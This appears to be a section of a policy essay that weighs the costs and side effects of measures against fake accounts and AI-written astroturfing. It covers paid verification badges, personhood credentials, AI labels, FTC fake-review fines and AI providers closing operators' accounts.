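In July 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, ordered mobile networks to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. The limit would hamper a campaign that texts voters from many cheap SIM cards, but it would hardly affect fake accounts, because a SIM card used to verify an account only has to receive a text. The rules also leave out WhatsApp and similar services, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

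### A badge that anyone can buy

Twitter, now called X, used to give blue checkmarks to prominent people and organisations after checking who they were. It now sells them by subscription. Charging for accounts might keep out operators who need thousands of them.

If the badge costs $8 a month, it adds 0.8 cents to the cost of each comment for an operator whose accounts each post 1,000 comments a month, and 40 cents for an honest user who posts 20. The fee would probably drive out sellers of fake likes, who earn less than a cent per account from an order, but it would not stop a client trying to sway a council vote. It also fails Spence's condition, because dishonest senders pay no more for the badge than honest ones.

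Buying the badge also helps the operator if readers still take it to mean that somebody has checked the account. The European Commission found X's badge deceptive under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, because anyone can buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who is behind the account (EU Reporter, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the Commission thought the badge exposed users to more scams, including impersonation. These are a regulator's legal findings, and they don't measure how much more readers trust a sockpuppet with a badge.

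The fine falls on the platform, so it makes faking more expensive only if X responds by checking its customers. The Commission also took two years to issue it after opening the case in December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine covered two other breaches, X's poor archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. Better access could matter more than the badge in the long run, because outsiders could use the data to find fake networks that the platform has missed.

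### One person, one account

The alternative to charging a fee is to limit accounts by the number of people. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which prove digitally that the holder is a real person and disclose nothing else about them. They require that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or connect what the holder does on different sites.

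A person might get a credential by showing a document or appearing at an office, then store it on a phone. When a website requires proof of a credential, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof confirms that the visitor holds a valid credential and gives the site a pseudonym that works only there. A credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site, so the holder can't sign up twice. It produces a different one on every other site, so sites can't match their records even if they cooperate with the issuer.

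Such a system would change both parts of the cost formula. Opening a second account would require a second person's credential, no matter how much the operator spent on phone numbers. A banned person could not come back under a new name, so each ban would use up an identity instead of a 10-cent account. The system would not stop anyone from posting text written by a model, but a councillor who wants to know how many residents oppose the cap could still count each resident once, whoever drafted the comment.

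The one-per-person limit applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers so that people can choose one they trust. If a site accepted five issuers, one person could open five accounts, and 18 people could write the 90 letters. That would still be a much tighter limit than exists today.

The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024 rely on their belief that AI could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. Similar systems exist, including one run by British Columbia, but there is no price data on how such credentials affect the market for fake accounts. Adler and colleagues don't recommend a particular design and call for more pilots.

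### Labels

Labeling messages as AI-written could make persuasion more expensive by reducing their effect, even though the label adds almost nothing to the cost of producing them. If a label halved a message's effect, each changed mind would cost twice as much.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) is the most direct test of whether labels make AI messages less persuasive. Participants read policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

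Other studies have found that labels do make people think somewhat less of a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that AI had written them, especially compared with the same arguments attributed to a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages that they knew came from AI. The results may differ because people's ratings of a message don't always match its effect on them. Someone may call an argument weak because a machine wrote it and still agree with it a little more afterward.

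AI labels might do more against a fake crowd, because readers would no longer mistake forty labelled accounts for forty neighbours. But people who fake crowds have no reason to label their accounts, so a labelling rule would mainly affect people who are honest about using AI. Platforms can add labels without the operator's cooperation, as X did when it began showing which country an account comes from. The Cambridge team supports country labels but found that many of the vendors in its study sell ways to get around them.

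### Fines for fake reviews and followers

In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, introduced a rule against fake reviews that also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots. According to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), buyers break this part of the rule only if they know, or have reason to know, that the followers are fake and use them to exaggerate their own influence "for a commercial purpose". Each violation can cost up to $53,088 (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*).

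A fine that large can deter sellers even when it is unlikely. If a fake review earns a seller $50, a chance of more than about one in 1,000 of paying the full fine would make buying it unprofitable on average. In 2020, the Facebook groups that He and colleagues tracked carried about 13,000 requests for reviews a day, so the FTC would have had to penalise about a dozen a day to reach that rate. One seller may have bought hundreds of reviews, so this could have taken far fewer cases.

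Enforcement has been much lighter than that. On December 22, 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). By then it had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). That case was mainly about false earnings claims.

The rule places no burden on honest shoppers and reviewers, but it doesn't cover most fake opinion. It would probably not cover the landlord's campaign, because comments against a cap on short lets are neither product reviews nor follower counts. A politician who buys followers to look popular with voters would also have a defence, because the purpose is not commercial.

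### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies can raise the cost of text by closing operators' accounts, but operators can download a model and run it themselves, as the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli campaigns of 2026 did. Adler and colleagues list downloadable models among the reasons mass misuse is becoming harder to prevent. If operators had no other model to turn to, closing accounts would be the most powerful measure, since it would raise the price of a comment from 0.007 cents back to Musser's 44 cents.

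A ban can then add no more than the cost of switching, which Musser estimates at up to 7.4 cents a post. Most of that is reviewers' time, so operators who post without review avoid nearly all of it.

Closing accounts still exposes careless operators and may slow down those who can't run their own model. But to find those accounts, a company has to look at what honest users write too, and it may refuse a real campaigner who asks for thirty versions of a letter. Companies have little legal reason to do more than they choose to. DLA Piper describes an order that found one AI company not responsible for fake reviews despite its earlier settlement with the FTC.

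### Who else pays

Requiring people to prove who they are can endanger those who most need to hide it. Adler and colleagues note that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments speak without fear of retribution, and that Chinese authorities have proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identities. They respond that a personhood credential proves that somebody exists without revealing who it is. They also warn that, without a better option, institutions overwhelmed by fakes may turn to systems that link people's names to everything they do online.

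The reply addresses the fear of being traced, but people could still be denied a credential. A government that issues the only accepted credential can silence dissidents by withholding it. It can also issue thousands to its own staff, which would help a state that already pays officials to post. Having several issuers reduces both dangers but lets each person hold several credentials. A website would also have to decide which governments' credentials to accept.

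A more immediate problem with fees is that they are harder on poor people. A $5 fee is three and a half hours' work at $1.41 an hour, the lowest wage in Musser's data on Russian troll farms, but 25 minutes' work at $12 an hour. Giving away the first credential would leave the cost to those who need more than one. But getting even a free credential takes a trip to an office, a suitable phone or a document that some people don't have. Adler and colleagues put equal access first among the problems that a system would have to solve.

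People could also rent out their credentials, since a credential that proves somebody is a real person does not prove that this person is the one typing. People have lent their identities cheaply before, as the Amazon reviewers did for a free product. If people rented out credentials for $5, an identity would again cost the operator $5, as in the example. The poorest people would have the most reason to rent theirs out.

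Renting people's credentials is harder to hide and to repeat than buying accounts. A campaign that rents ninety credentials involves ninety people who could tell a reporter about it. Those people also risk a permanent ban from the site, so anyone who values their own account should charge more. But someone who never uses the site loses nothing from a ban, and intermediaries can keep the client's name from the people they recruit. Renting would therefore continue, at a price that depends on how often sites detect it and what the credential's owner loses when they do.

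Higher costs also favour those who can pay them. At $5.10 a name, ninety fake letters cost $459, which would deter a landlord with $200 at stake but not a trade association with $100,000 at stake. If faking a crowd becomes expensive, newspapers, influencers and companies that run chatbots also gain an advantage, because they already have real audiences and don't need fake accounts.

Cheap fake accounts don't help the weaker side much, because a stronger opponent, such as a trade association, can buy them too. A limit of one letter per person works differently from a fee. A tenants' group with 300 members could send 300 letters at almost no cost, while the association would have to find and pay 300 people willing to lend their names. The limit wouldn't affect chatbot companies, which can reach millions of people without impersonating anyone.
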